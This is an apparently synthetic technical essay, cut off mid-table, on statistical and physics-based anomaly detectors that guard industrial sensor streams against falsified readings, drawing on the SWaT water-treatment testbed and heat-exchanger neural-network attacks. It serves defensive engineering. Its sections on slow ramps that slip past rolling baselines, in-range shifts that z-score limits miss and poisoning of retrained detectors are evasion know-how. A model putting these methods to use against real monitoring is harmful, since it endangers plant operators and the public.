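# Statistical and physics-based anomaly detectors as a defence against adversarial sensor inputs

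## What the check has to do, and against whom

An anomaly detector for sensor data compares incoming readings with a record of normal operation and flags those that fit it badly. Engineers have long used such detectors to find broken instruments, and they now also use them to check the inputs to computer models for tampering. Weather forecasts, estimates of a reactor's state and maintenance schedules all depend on sensor readings, so a person who can alter the readings can change the result without touching the model.

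At a water utility, for example, sensors measure tank levels, flows, pressures and water chemistry. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and switch pumps and valves. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) compares them to a household thermostat. The controllers also send the readings over wires, radio, cellular links or the internet to a central computer, where staff watch them on dashboards.

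A sensor stream is the sequence of readings from one or more sensors over time. The downstream model is whatever acts on the stream, which may be a large neural network or a controller's rule that a pump should start when a tank is full. The detector sits between the two. It takes the stream in windows (short runs of consecutive readings, sometimes a single one), scores each window, and passes or flags it. The response to a flag is a separate decision. An operator may look at a screen, the system may fall back on another instrument, or the plant may stop. The more disruptive or expensive the response is, the fewer mistaken flags people will tolerate.

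An attacker can alter a reading at the sensor or on its way to the model. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) gives counterfeit GPS signals, sound that disturbs a gyroscope, and electromagnetic interference on a magnetometer as examples of attacks on the sensor. In those cases a secure network can still deliver a wrong number. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) describes two ways to change a reading in transit, which are intercepting messages between two devices and taking over a controller or gateway. The detector therefore has to read the same values as the model. If it taps the network before the point of tampering, it will check clean data while the model works from altered data.

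According to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, attacks in the summer of 2026 hit water systems in at least a dozen US states, locked operators out of their controllers and in several cases gave the attackers remote access to pumps and valves. The report does not mention falsified readings.

### The SWaT testbed

Much of the published evidence on these detectors comes from one small plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, from raw-water intake through chemical dosing and filtration to reverse osmosis. It has 51 sensors and actuators (pumps and valves that the controllers can switch). *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes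 the recording that most studies use. In December 2015 the researchers ran the plant continuously for eleven days and logged every channel once a second. They left it alone for seven days and attacked it during the other four, intercepting packets on the network between the controllers and the supervisory computer and replacing the real values with false ones.

One of these attacks raised the reading of LIT-301, the level gauge on the tank that feeds the ultrafiltration stage, to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller pumps water onward when that tank is too full, so it ran the pump while the real level fell below the low mark. If the attack had lasted longer, the tank would have run dry and the pumps would have been damaged.

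Published counts of the attacks in the SWaT dataset differ. Goh and colleagues, from the plant's own team, count 36, of which 26 touched a single point in the plant, and say that they lasted from a few minutes to an hour. iTrust's dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) both give 41 for the same release. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, start from 36 attacks but score 35, because they treat each unbroken run of rows with an attack label as one attack. One of their runs lasts ten hours, which is hard to reconcile with the one-hour maximum that Goh and colleagues report. A claim to have caught some number of SWaT attacks should therefore state the total it is counted against.

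### Fault, false reading, adversarial input

Sensor readings can become abnormal without an attack. Between the seven quiet days and the attack days, SWaT's chemical analysers drifted by up to 18 standard deviations from their earlier behaviour, which Nijsse and colleagues attribute to depleted reagents and fouled probes. A detector that limits each reading's z-score (its distance from the sensor's normal mean, in standard deviations) to 3 or so would flag such a channel almost continuously. In their own detector, the drift and a numerical bug in the data scaling reduced precision to 0.16, so only about 16 of every 100 flagged time steps belonged to an attack. Performance recovered when they dropped the analysers, but the detector no longer monitors the readings that govern chemical dosing.

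Drift of this kind is a fault, an instrument error that nobody caused deliberately. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) points out that mistaking a fault for an attack, or the reverse, leads to the wrong repair and can make the damage worse. For example, replacing a probe does not stop an intruder on the network.

A false but possible reading is a different problem, and a Paris thermometer probably gave one on 15 April 2026. The temperature at the Météo-France station at Charles de Gaulle airport peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then climbed from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to station data reported in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, used this station to settle bets on the day's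 high in Paris, and one trader made more than $21,000. Météo-France filed a complaint for tampering, and the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section opened an inquiry on 4 May, according to Clubic's *Polymarket bloqué en France* (2026). Weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but the cause was still unconfirmed when Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim wrote *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (2026).

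The downstream model here takes the highest reading of the day. It did that correctly on 15 April, but if someone did heat the sensor, the result was a temperature that Paris did not reach. A better model would not have helped, because even a flawless forecaster would go wrong if it started from a false 21.9 °C.

Testing that reading alone would not have helped either. Such a test passes or flags each value the sensor might report, so it must treat a real 21.9 °C and a 21.9 °C produced by a hairdryer alike. If it flags the false reading, it also flags every warm spring evening when the thermometer correctly reads 21.9 °C. Moving the limit or refining the statistics does not solve this problem as long as the input is one value. The same holds for any in-range perturbation, meaning an altered reading that stays within the values the sensor shows in normal operation.

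Comparison with other measurements exposed the Paris readings. The jump stood out against the minutes before it, and humidity at the station plunged at about the same time on 15 April. After a similar spike on 6 April, a meteorologist cited in Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) noted that other stations had recorded nothing similar. Someone using a hairdryer more patiently could have smoothed out the jump, but the readings would still have differed from those at neighbouring stations.

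The altered readings in an adversarial input describe a physically possible situation, but the model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) searched for such inputs to neural networks that predict the flow in a heat exchanger. They found that changing as few as one of 102 input values, within physical bounds, could make the prediction badly wrong.

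We can distinguish this from the Paris case by imagining that an exact simulation of the physics receives the altered readings. If the simulation also gives a wrong answer, the problem is in the readings, and retraining the model won't help. If the simulation's answer barely changes while the model's changes a lot, the problem is in the model, and retraining or replacing it may help. The detector sees only the inputs, so its task is the same in both cases, and an attacker may well combine the two.

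### Threshold, false-alarm rate, detection rate

A detector gives each window a score, such as a z-score, and flags the window if the score is above a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean readings or windows that it flags. The detection rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked windows, that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, and a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so either figure is nearly useless without the other.

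Designers commonly set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on clean data, which already implies a false-alarm rate. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses readings from a liquid-sodium test loop at Argonne National Laboratory. For two of its four detectors, it sets the threshold at the 85th percentile of the training errors, so about 15% of clean training windows lie above it. The data have one step every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a detector that scored each step would raise about 430 false alarms a day. (The paper compares detectors across all thresholds, so this choice does not drive the comparison, but an operator has to pick one.) Nijsse and colleagues use the 99.5th percentile, which implies a rate of 0.5%. With a step every five seconds, that is still about 86 false alarms a day. Both estimates assume that future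 clean data will look like past clean data, and SWaT's analysers show how that can fail. Deciding which data count as "clean" also takes judgement. SWaT started from empty tanks and needed five to six hours to settle, so Nijsse and colleagues cut the first six hours from the record.

A detection rate depends heavily on whether it counts attacks or rows. In the version of SWaT that Nijsse and colleagues score, the 35 attacks cover 10,931 five-second rows, and one ten-hour attack accounts for roughly 7,200 of them. A detector that caught this attack completely and missed the other 34 would have a detection rate of 3% by attack and about 66% by row. Overall accuracy, the share of all rows classified correctly, is also misleading, because most rows are normal. *DKD-KAN* (2026) gives the share of attack samples as 12.14%, so a detector that never flags anything is right about 88% of the time.

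Goh and colleagues labelled rows as attacked only from the logged start to the logged end of each attack. In one attack, they shut off a pump and held the raw-water tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes, and the plant then took nearly two hours to settle. Flagging the disturbed plant during those two hours is useful, but row-by-row scoring counts every such flag as a false alarm.

### What the attacker can do

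A detection rate measures how well a detector works against a particular attacker. That attacker is defined by how many sensors they control, whether they can change values or only timing, what they know about the model and the detector, and how long they can sustain the attack.

Whether comparing sensors can expose an attack depends on how many of them the attacker controls. Suppose a tank has a level gauge and flow meters on its only inlet and outlet. If an attacker falsifies only the level, the flow readings will contradict it. An attacker who controls all three sensors can report false levels and flows that agree with each other. Someone with a hairdryer can falsify one thermometer, whereas a compromised gateway may carry the readings from a whole section of a plant.

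Timing is a separate question because an attack may contain no abnormal values. Blakely and colleagues altered copies of their recorded data in several ways, including delays of up to 30 seconds and replays of up to 30 minutes of earlier readings. The sensor really produced every value in a replay, so a limit on values won't catch it. An attacker may also control only timing. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) showed that attackers with no access to a network traffic detector can degrade detection for some kinds of traffic just by changing when they send their own packets, which moves observations into a different window.

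A fixed attack is prepared without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector and its threshold. Suppose the detector flags any z-score above 3. It catches a fixed attack that shifts a reading by five standard deviations, but an attacker who knows the limit can shift the reading by 2.9 instead. The designer then needs to know how much harm a shift of 2.9 can do, which the detection rate does not measure. Studies assume very different levels of attacker knowledge. The attackers in Roy and colleagues can run the model and know the sensor types and operating ranges. The strongest attackers in Nijsse and colleagues, who tamper with the data used to train a detector, know every rule of the check and its exact tolerance.

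The SWaT attacks were recorded in December 2015, so they stay the same whatever detector someone later tunes on the recording. A high detection rate on them is evidence about attackers who do not know, or do not care, that a detector is there.

In Paris, the interference had to last only 12 minutes, because one high reading is enough to set a daily maximum. Draining a tank takes longer, and an attacker with time can change the readings slowly. In one SWaT attack the false level fell by 1 mm a second, which is a tiny change between readings but comes to 600 mm in ten minutes. Ransomware groups stay inside industrial networks for an average of 42 days, according to the security company Dragos, cited by Nijsse and colleagues. A longer attack gives the detector more readings, but only a detector that adds up evidence over time can use them.

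## Setting a limit on each sensor, and what it lets through

The simplest detector treats every sensor separately. The designer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a stretch of clean data from the sensor. The detector then converts each new reading x to a z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, and flags the reading if |z| exceeds a limit, usually 3.

The three-standard-deviation limit comes from factory quality control. *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains that if a quantity varies by chance alone and follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.0027. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, converts this into one false alarm every 370 points on average, or about one every six minutes for a sensor read once a second.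 NIST describes the choice of limit as arbitrary and leaves it to the managers who bear the risk of chasing false alarms. The limit is also used outside factories, as in CMAR's *QC Tests & Thresholds*, which sets limits for coastal ocean sensors at the historical mean plus or minus three standard deviations.

The estimates of μ and σ need enough data. With 100 independent clean readings, the estimated σ is typically off by about 7%. An estimate 7% too low turns a limit of 3 into an effective limit of 2.79 and roughly doubles the false-alarm rate, while one 7% too high halves it.

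Some designers skip the calculation and pick a limit by eye. *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026) describes a microcontroller-based detector that monitors a compressor's power use. It computes a z-score for each of five features, averages their absolute values and flags an average above 2.5, a limit chosen because it separated normal from abnormal cycles during training. Averaging makes this limit much looser than it looks when only one feature is abnormal. A normal feature's absolute z-score averages about 0.8, so if four features are normal, the fifth has to reach about 9.3 to trigger a flag.

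### Range, rate-of-change and rolling-window limits

The US Integrated Ocean Observing System's quality-control manual for temperature and salinity data (IOOS, 2020) describes the common types of sensor limit. It deals with faulty instruments, not attackers.

The range test fails a reading that the sensor could not physically output, and marks as suspect a reading outside a narrower span the operator chooses, such as −2.5 to 40 °C for sea temperature. A seasonal version tightens the span by time of year, for example to 12–18 °C in spring. The spike test compares a reading with the average of the readings just before and after it. The flat-line test fails a sensor that has repeated the same value five times, allowing for rounding.

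These tests are good at finding gross faults, such as a cut wire, a dead transmitter or a stuck gauge, and they also catch crude tampering. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) plots one SWaT attack in which the LIT-301 tank level fell below its lower limit, which a range test would flag. A flat-line test would probably have caught the attackers who held SWaT's raw-water level at 700 mm for 12 minutes. But a gauge may also sit still when nobody is filling its tank, and an attacker can defeat the test by adding a little noise to the false value. These checks are still worth having, because Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, found that very simple checks could match complex detectors on four industrial datasets.

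The rate-of-change test needs more care. In one example from IOOS, the test flags a reading that differs from the previous one by more than three standard deviations, calculated over the previous 25 hours to allow for daily and tidal cycles. If that rule were applied to air temperature on a day when it had swung smoothly through 10 °C, the standard deviation would be 3.5 °C, and only a jump of more than 10.6 °C between two readings would raise a flag. The 5 °C rise at Charles de Gaulle airport would have passed even if it had happened in a single step. Comparing each change with the spread of normal changes, instead of the spread of the readings, gives a far tighter test.

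Even a tight rate limit restricts only how fast a false reading can change. The SWaT attack that lowered a level reading by 1 mm a second would pass a limit of 2 mm a second, and once a false reading has moved far enough, the attacker can hold it there without breaking the limit.

A rolling-window limit uses the mean and standard deviation of the most recent readings. It suits a sensor whose normal level changes with the season or the load, and it is good at catching sudden jumps. However, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) show in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* that when a reading is included in the sample used to calculate the mean and standard deviation, its z-score cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n, where n is the sample size. For ten readings the maximum is 2.85, so a ten-reading window that includes the newest reading can never trigger a limit of 3, however extreme that reading is. Leaving the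 new reading out of its own baseline avoids this problem.

IOOS also requires operators to publish their thresholds with the data. Scientists need the thresholds to know how the data were filtered, but an attacker can use them to see exactly how far a reading can move without being flagged.

### Why a limit of 3 may never fire

The bigger problem lies in the shape of the data. Suppose a sensor's clean readings spread evenly between a low value a and a high value b. Their mean is the midpoint, and their standard deviation is (b − a)/√12, about 0.29 of the range. The furthest that a reading can get from the mean without leaving the range is half the range, (b − a)/2. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives the largest possible z-score:

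z = √12 / 2 = √3 ≈ 1.73

Neither a limit of 3 nor a limit of 2 can trigger an alarm on a value inside the range. A limit of 3 allows a band 1.73 times as wide as the range, so it also passes some readings that the plant never produces.

In their published heat-exchanger data, Roy and colleagues drew the inlet temperature uniformly from an operating range of 263 to 323 K (−10 to 50 °C). The training data has a mean of 292.43 K and a standard deviation of 17.033 K, so a limit of three standard deviations on either side accepts readings from 241 to 343 K (−32 to 70 °C). The highest z-score within the operating range is 1.79, slightly above the theoretical maximum of √3 because the sample mean and standard deviation are slightly below their theoretical values. An attacker could therefore move the reading from one end of the operating range to the other, a change of 60 K, without triggering the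 check.

Inlet velocity is similar. It ranges from 4.0 to 5.0 m/s, with a mean of 4.5145 and a standard deviation of 0.2615, so the 3-sigma band is 3.73 to 5.30 m/s. The published standard deviation is smaller than the 0.289 of a uniform distribution over the sensor's range, so the largest z-score inside the range rises to 1.97, still well short of 3.

For both inputs, a range test at the operating limits is strictly better than a z-score limit of 3, because it flags everything the z-score limit would flag, as well as the readings between the two limits. It still passes every value inside the operating range.

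Readings that gather at the ends of the range make things worse, because they increase the standard deviation. A quantity that follows a daily sine wave never has a z-score above √2, about 1.41. If a tank is full half the time and empty the other half, its mean level is half full and its standard deviation is also half the tank, so full and empty both have an absolute z-score of 1. A half-full tank has a z-score of 0, so the detector treats it as the most normal reading possible, even though the tank is almost never at that level.

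An unequal split helps only if it is extreme. If the tank is full a fraction p of the time and empty otherwise, an empty reading scores −√(p/(1 − p)), which reaches −3 only when the tank is full at least 90% of the time. For any distribution, at most a tenth of the clean readings can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean, and at most a tenth that far below it. A limit of 3 therefore will not catch an attacker who copies a state at either end of the scale that the plant is in more than a tenth of the time.

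### Small shifts in Gaussian readings

Limits of this kind work best on a sensor that measures a steady quantity with Gaussian noise, but even there they are weak against small shifts. If an attacker adds one standard deviation to every reading, a limit of three standard deviations flags a reading only when noise adds at least two more, which happens about 2% of the time. The probability rises to 16% for a shift of two standard deviations and 50% for a shift of three.

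Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* gives the average number of samples before a point falls outside the limits as 1/p, where p is the chance that any one point does so. By these figures, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 readings on average to raise a flag. That is under a minute for a sensor read once a second, but a clean sensor also raises a flag every six minutes or so, so an operator who sees a single flag has little reason to suspect an attack.

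Averaging n independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/√n, so a constant shift becomes √n times larger relative to the noise. The table gives the chance that a detector with a limit of 3 flags a single window when it tests the average of the window's n readings.

| Shift added by the attacker | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 9 | n = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.6% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 31% |
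| 1 standard deviation | 2.3% | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 84% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Using a window of 25 readings makes a shift of one standard deviation, otherwise nearly invisible, nearly certain to raise a flag. However, the window delays detection, and the detector may miss an attack that lasts for less than a window. CUSUM, a running sum of deviations, also uses past readings, and Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, recommend such methods against small, persistent changes.

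All of these gains depend on the readings being independent, which successive readings from a physical plant rarely are. Minitab's *Assistant Variables Control Charts*, guidance from a statistics software company, also lists normally distributed and independent observations as the conditions under which control charts work best. A tank that is slightly fuller than usual now will still be slightly fuller a second later. If 90% of each deviation carries over to the next reading, n readings give only about as much information as n/19 independent ones, and catching a shift of one standard deviation takes about eight minutes instead of 25 seconds. At 99% carry-over, it takes about 83 minutes.

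A designer who ignores this will also get far too many false alarms. Suppose the carry-over is 90% and the detector averages 25 readings but assumes the average has a standard deviation of σ/√25. The true standard deviation is about 3.5 times larger, so a limit meant to flag 0.27% of clean windows flags about 39%. The safe method is to compute the averages on clean data and then measure their standard deviation directly.

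Correlation also bears on a claim about WADI, a water-distribution testbed connected to SWaT. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that three of WADI's 15 attacks were injections smaller than one standard deviation of normal process noise, and concludes that this fundamentally limits how many attacks any unsupervised detector can find. That seems too strong, because detectability also depends on how quickly the plant's noise dies away and how long the attack lasts. WADI's attacks last about 11 minutes on average, or some 665 readings at one a second. If readings were independent, a shift of half a standard deviation over that time would be 13 standard deviations of the average, which is easy to detect. At 90% carry-over, a limit of 3 standard deviations on the 11-minute average would still catch the shift about half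 the time. At around 99%, the chance drops to about 2%.

### The cost of many sensors

Few plants have only one sensor, and a detector that checks 100 channels once a second makes 8.64 million tests a day. At a limit of 3, with 0.0027 false alarms per test, that is about 23,000 false alarms a day. *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations* (Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several real systems. At the same limit and sampling rate, SWaT's 51 channels would give about 11,900 false alarms a day, and WADI's 123 about 28,700. A nuclear turbogenerator with 295 channels, sampled once a minute, would give about 1,150.

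To limit false alarms to one a day over 100 channels, each test must have a false-alarm probability of about one in 8.6 million, which requires a limit of about 5.3 standard deviations. At that limit, the check rarely flags moderate tampering. It flags a shift of three standard deviations on about 1% of readings, and takes an average of about 32 hours to first flag a shift of one standard deviation.

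The expected total of 23,000 flagged readings is the same whether or not the readings are independent, because expected counts add up either way. It does assume that each reading is Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation the designer knows. Independence affects how the flags are spread over time. If all the readings are independent, about 24% of seconds will have at least one flag, scattered through the day. If they are correlated, the flags come in bursts. If each excursion past the limit lasted 30 seconds, the same 23,000 flags would make up fewer than 800 separate episodes, which is more manageable but still far too many for anyone to investigate.

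The Gaussian assumption is harder to defend for a limit of 5.3 standard deviations than for a limit of 3. SWaT's seven clean days contain about 605,000 readings per channel, and a Gaussian sensor would be expected to pass 5.3 only 0.07 times in that record, so the data cannot confirm that the limit will give the planned false-alarm rate. Even at 3, a modest departure from the Gaussian shape matters. In an example from NIST, a count that follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8 has a 0.009 chance of passing the upper limit, when the intended chance was about 0.001.

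For the same number of false alarms, averaging readings detects a small, sustained shift better than raising the limit on single readings. A detector that tests the average of each successive block of 25 readings on each of the 100 channels makes 345,600 tests a day, and a limit of about 4.7 standard deviations of the average gives one false alarm a day. If the readings are independent, each block has about a 63% chance of flagging a shift of one standard deviation in the readings, compared with less than one in 100,000 for a single reading tested at 5.3 standard deviations. A cruder method is to require two consecutive flags on the same side, which cuts the 23,000 false alarms a day to about 31, again only if successive readings are independent.

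### Limits for each regime or position

Much of the weakness comes from pooling data from different operating states. For example, a flow meter on a pipe whose pump runs half the time might read 0 when the pump is off and average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, when it is on. Over the whole record, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.25. If an attacker reports 2.0 while the pump is running, the z-score is 0.6 against the whole record but −10 against the readings taken with the pump on.

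NOAA's *List of Quality Control Tests Sorted by the Test Numbers* includes a check that an ocean observation lies within three standard deviations of the average for its location and month. For machines, the natural reference is the individual unit's own history. *ConfGuard* (2026), which tests defences for predictive-maintenance software, found that an attacker who kept readings within a fixed physical range could still cause false alarms on 52.9% of windows from healthy equipment. Basing the limit on each unit's history reduced this to 4.6% in one configuration. The fixed range also gave no protection against attacks that suppress a genuine warning.

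Limits can also vary with position. One input to Roy and colleagues' heat-exchanger models is the heat flux at 100 points along the wall, and they list one mean (12,588 W/m²) and standard deviation (6,303 W/m²) for all 100. A reading of 12,588 W/m² therefore has a z-score of 0 anywhere on the wall. But the flux follows half a sine wave that peaks between 8,000 and 20,000 W/m² and is close to zero at both ends. One hundredth of the way along, the formula allows at most about 630 W/m², and limits computed separately for that point would give 12,588 a z-score of more than 100. (The formula implies an overall mean of about 8,900, well below the published one, so the actual profiles may differ somewhat, but the effect is large enough to remain.) The gain is much smaller in the middle of the wall, where the flux ranges from 8,000 to 20,000 and a 3-sigma band computed separately would still run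 from about 3,600 to 24,400.

That last band is the √3 result again, at a smaller scale. Dividing the data narrows the range within which an attacker can work, but the same problem remains inside each regime. The detector also has to identify which regime applies. If the pump's on/off signal travels through the same gateway as the flow reading, an attacker who controls the gateway can falsify both and choose the limits that suit the attack. Changes of regime also cause false alarms, because the flow takes a few seconds to build up after the pump starts. Every division leaves less clean data for each estimate, and a plant in its first year of operation has data from only one July.

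### Robust estimates

Another weakness is that the "clean" data may contain faults or undetected attacks, which inflate the standard deviation and loosen the limit. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate this with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two outliers, 8.2 and 8.3. The outliers raise the mean and standard deviation so much that their own z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91.

The modified z-score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their median. It is calculated as 0.6745 (x − median)/MAD. The constant makes it comparable to an ordinary z-score for Gaussian data. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a limit of 3.5, and the two outliers now score about 26. Almost half the data would have to be bad before the median and MAD broke down completely.

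The modified z-score protects the estimates from contamination, but it does not help with a sensor whose normal readings fill a wide range. For evenly spread readings, the MAD is a quarter of the range, so the largest modified z-score inside the range is 0.6745 × 2, or 1.35. This is further below its limit of 3.5 than the ordinary z-score's maximum of 1.73 is below its limit of 3.

The robust version can fail in the opposite direction on a sensor with two states. If a tank is full 60% of the time and empty the other 40%, the median is the full level, and the MAD measures only the small variations around that level. Every empty reading gets a very large score, so the detector flags normal operation 40% of the time. If more than half of the readings are identical, as they may be on a pipe that is usually shut, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. Robust estimates work best when computed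 separately for each regime.

### Rolling baselines and slow drift

A fixed baseline goes out of date as plants change and instruments drift, as SWaT's chemical analysers did. Drift can also affect more elaborate detectors. When Zhevnenko and colleagues added gradual drift to their test data, a detector that estimates the probability of each window performed far worse on two datasets, but only slightly worse on SWaT. Rolling baselines are the obvious response, since they adjust to slow changes and leave sudden ones visible.

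They absorb an attacker's slow changes too. Suppose the baseline is the average of the last W readings, and the attacker adds a little more to each reading, so that the false value moves by D standard deviations over each window. Once the whole window lies on this ramp, the newest reading is D/2 standard deviations ahead of the window's mean. The ramp also widens the spread of the window, from 1 to √(1 + D²/12) in the same units. Leaving aside the noise in the newest reading, its z-score is about

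z = (D/2) / √(1 + D²/12)

As D grows, this approaches √3. Readings on a steady ramp are spread evenly over a range, so the bound for an even spread applies, and the z-score cannot reach 3 however steep the ramp is.

At D = 6, the newest reading is three standard deviations ahead of the window's mean, and the window's own standard deviation has doubled. The limit is now six of the original standard deviations from the mean, so a reading is flagged only if noise adds the other three. The chance of a flag is about 0.13% per reading, half the false-alarm rate on clean data, so an operator would see fewer alarms during the attack than before it.

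The ramp is easiest to detect near its start, because most of the window still holds genuine readings and its spread is small. For D = 6, the chance of a flag rises to nearly 4% per reading about a third of the way through the first window. An attacker can avoid most of this risk by starting more slowly. At one standard deviation per window, the flag rate never gets far above 0.45%, compared with 0.27% for clean data. With a one-day window, that pace would move the reading by ten standard deviations in ten days.

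Retraining a detector on recent data gives attackers the same opening. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* demonstrates attacks on neural-network detectors that operators retrain on live data. The attacker sends false signals from compromised sensors, and the detector learns from them to accept a later attack.

A longer window forces the attacker to go more slowly, but it also takes longer to adjust to real changes in the process. It is safer to keep a fixed limit alongside the rolling one, and to have a person check the instrument before anyone moves the fixed limit. The fixed limit caps the total drift, but it must be at least as wide as the sensor's normal range. For the heat exchanger's inlet temperature, a slow attacker could still move the reading anywhere between 263 and 323 K.

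## Two experiments in which in-range inputs passed

The detector limits described so far can let in-range readings pass, but an attacker still has to find one that does damage. Two research groups searched for such readings, one against neural networks that model a heat exchanger and the other against a weather forecasting model. Both found harmful inputs and concluded that statistical checks would not stop them. However, neither group ran the kind of detector that an engineer would put in front of the model, so their experiments don't fully support that conclusion.

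### The heat exchanger

Roy and colleagues trained four neural operators, which are networks that predict a whole field from a set of conditions. The inputs were the inlet speed, the inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. The outputs were the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points in the channel. They trained the networks on 1,236 simulated cases and kept 310 for testing. On clean test cases, all four came within about 1.3% to 1.5% of the simulation.

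The attack is an automated search called differential evolution. For each test case, the program picks one, three, five or ten of the 102 inputs, tries replacement values, and keeps the candidates that change the network's prediction most. It then combines the best candidates into new ones, for up to 150 rounds. The attacker does not need to see inside the network, and an attack takes about two minutes.

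Every replacement value had to lie within one standard deviation of the training mean, but the change from the original reading could be larger. An inlet temperature of 323 K could become 275.4 K, a shift of 2.8 standard deviations.

In the main results, an attack counts as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 30%. The last column gives the best result from altering inputs at random, with 50 tries per test case.

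| Network | 1 input altered | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Best random result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 0.6% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 1.6% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 8.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |

The networks had almost the same accuracy on clean data, so ordinary validation did not reveal that S-DeepONet was much easier to attack. A designer who tested S-DeepONet with only a standard gradient-based attack would also have thought it fairly safe, because with three inputs altered that attack succeeded 6% of the time, against 94% for the search.

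The random baseline shows that a searching attacker finds weaknesses that chance rarely hits, but it is less informative about sensor faults. Every successful one-input attack on three of the networks, and 79% of those on S-DeepONet, changed the inlet speed or the inlet temperature. If a random try is equally likely to pick any of the 102 inputs, it has a 1 in 51 chance of picking one of those two. Fifty tries would miss both about 37% of the time, whereas the search could test up to 6,000 candidates. A badly calibrated inlet thermometer might therefore do much more harm than the random results suggest.

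### The z-score test looked at the outputs

Roy and colleagues report in their abstract that all successful single-point attacks "pass z-score anomaly detection". The test checked the network's predictions rather than the sensor readings, and flagged any prediction more than three standard deviations from the network's predictions on clean test cases.

When the attacker altered one input, every successful attack on every network passed. With three or more altered, the pass rate ranged from 0% to 28%, and it was zero in nine of the twelve combinations of network and number of inputs. S-DeepONet was the most vulnerable once the attacker could alter three inputs, but the output test caught all of those attacks.

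A likely explanation is that a different inlet speed is just another operating condition, so the network's flow prediction resembles other normal predictions. An attack on three inputs has to alter at least one heat-flux value, which produces a profile the network never saw in training and probably an unusual output.

The 100% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the definition of success varies between rows of the table. For NOMAD, success means a change of more than 30%, which one-input attacks achieved in only about 27 cases. If a test flags none of 27 attacks, its true detection rate could still be about 10%. The table also has no pass rate for clean outputs, so the output test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

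Roy and colleagues argued that tests on the inputs would miss the altered readings, but they did not measure this. The argument is sound for limits that use one mean and standard deviation per type of input. Each replacement value is chosen to lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so a z-score limit of 2 or 3 cannot flag it. Clean inlet readings are evenly spread and can have z-scores of up to √3, so about 42% of them are further from the mean than any altered reading.

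They extended the argument to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings is from normal, allowing for how they vary together. They reasoned that each altered input adds at most 1 to the squared distance. Ten altered inputs would therefore raise a typical clean score of about 102 to at most about 112, below a common threshold of about 127.

This reasoning treats the 102 inputs as independent, but they are strongly dependent. The 100 heat-flux values all follow one half-sine curve, so the peak flux determines all of them. A clean case therefore has only three free quantities: speed, temperature and peak flux. Changing one heat-flux value moves the profile off the curve, and a distance that accounted for the dependence would rise sharply, even if the new value were ordinary on its own.

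### Limits at each position on the wall

An engineer could catch many of the heat-flux attacks without a multivariate test. Roy and colleagues use one mean and standard deviation for the whole profile, so they permit replacement values from 6,285 to 18,891 W/m² at every position, even near the ends of the wall, where the clean flux is close to zero. The calculation below, which is not theirs, applies their half-sine formula to the positions attacked most often.

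The attacks on S-DeepONet clustered at the last three of the 100 positions. That network reads the profile in order, so the final values have the most influence on its result. If the positions are evenly spaced from one end of the wall to the other, the clean flux there is:

| Position | Highest clean value | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of the smallest permitted replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
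| Third from the end | 1,270 W/m² | 890 W/m² | 220 W/m² | 25 |
| Second from the end | 630 W/m² | 440 W/m² | 110 W/m² | 53 |
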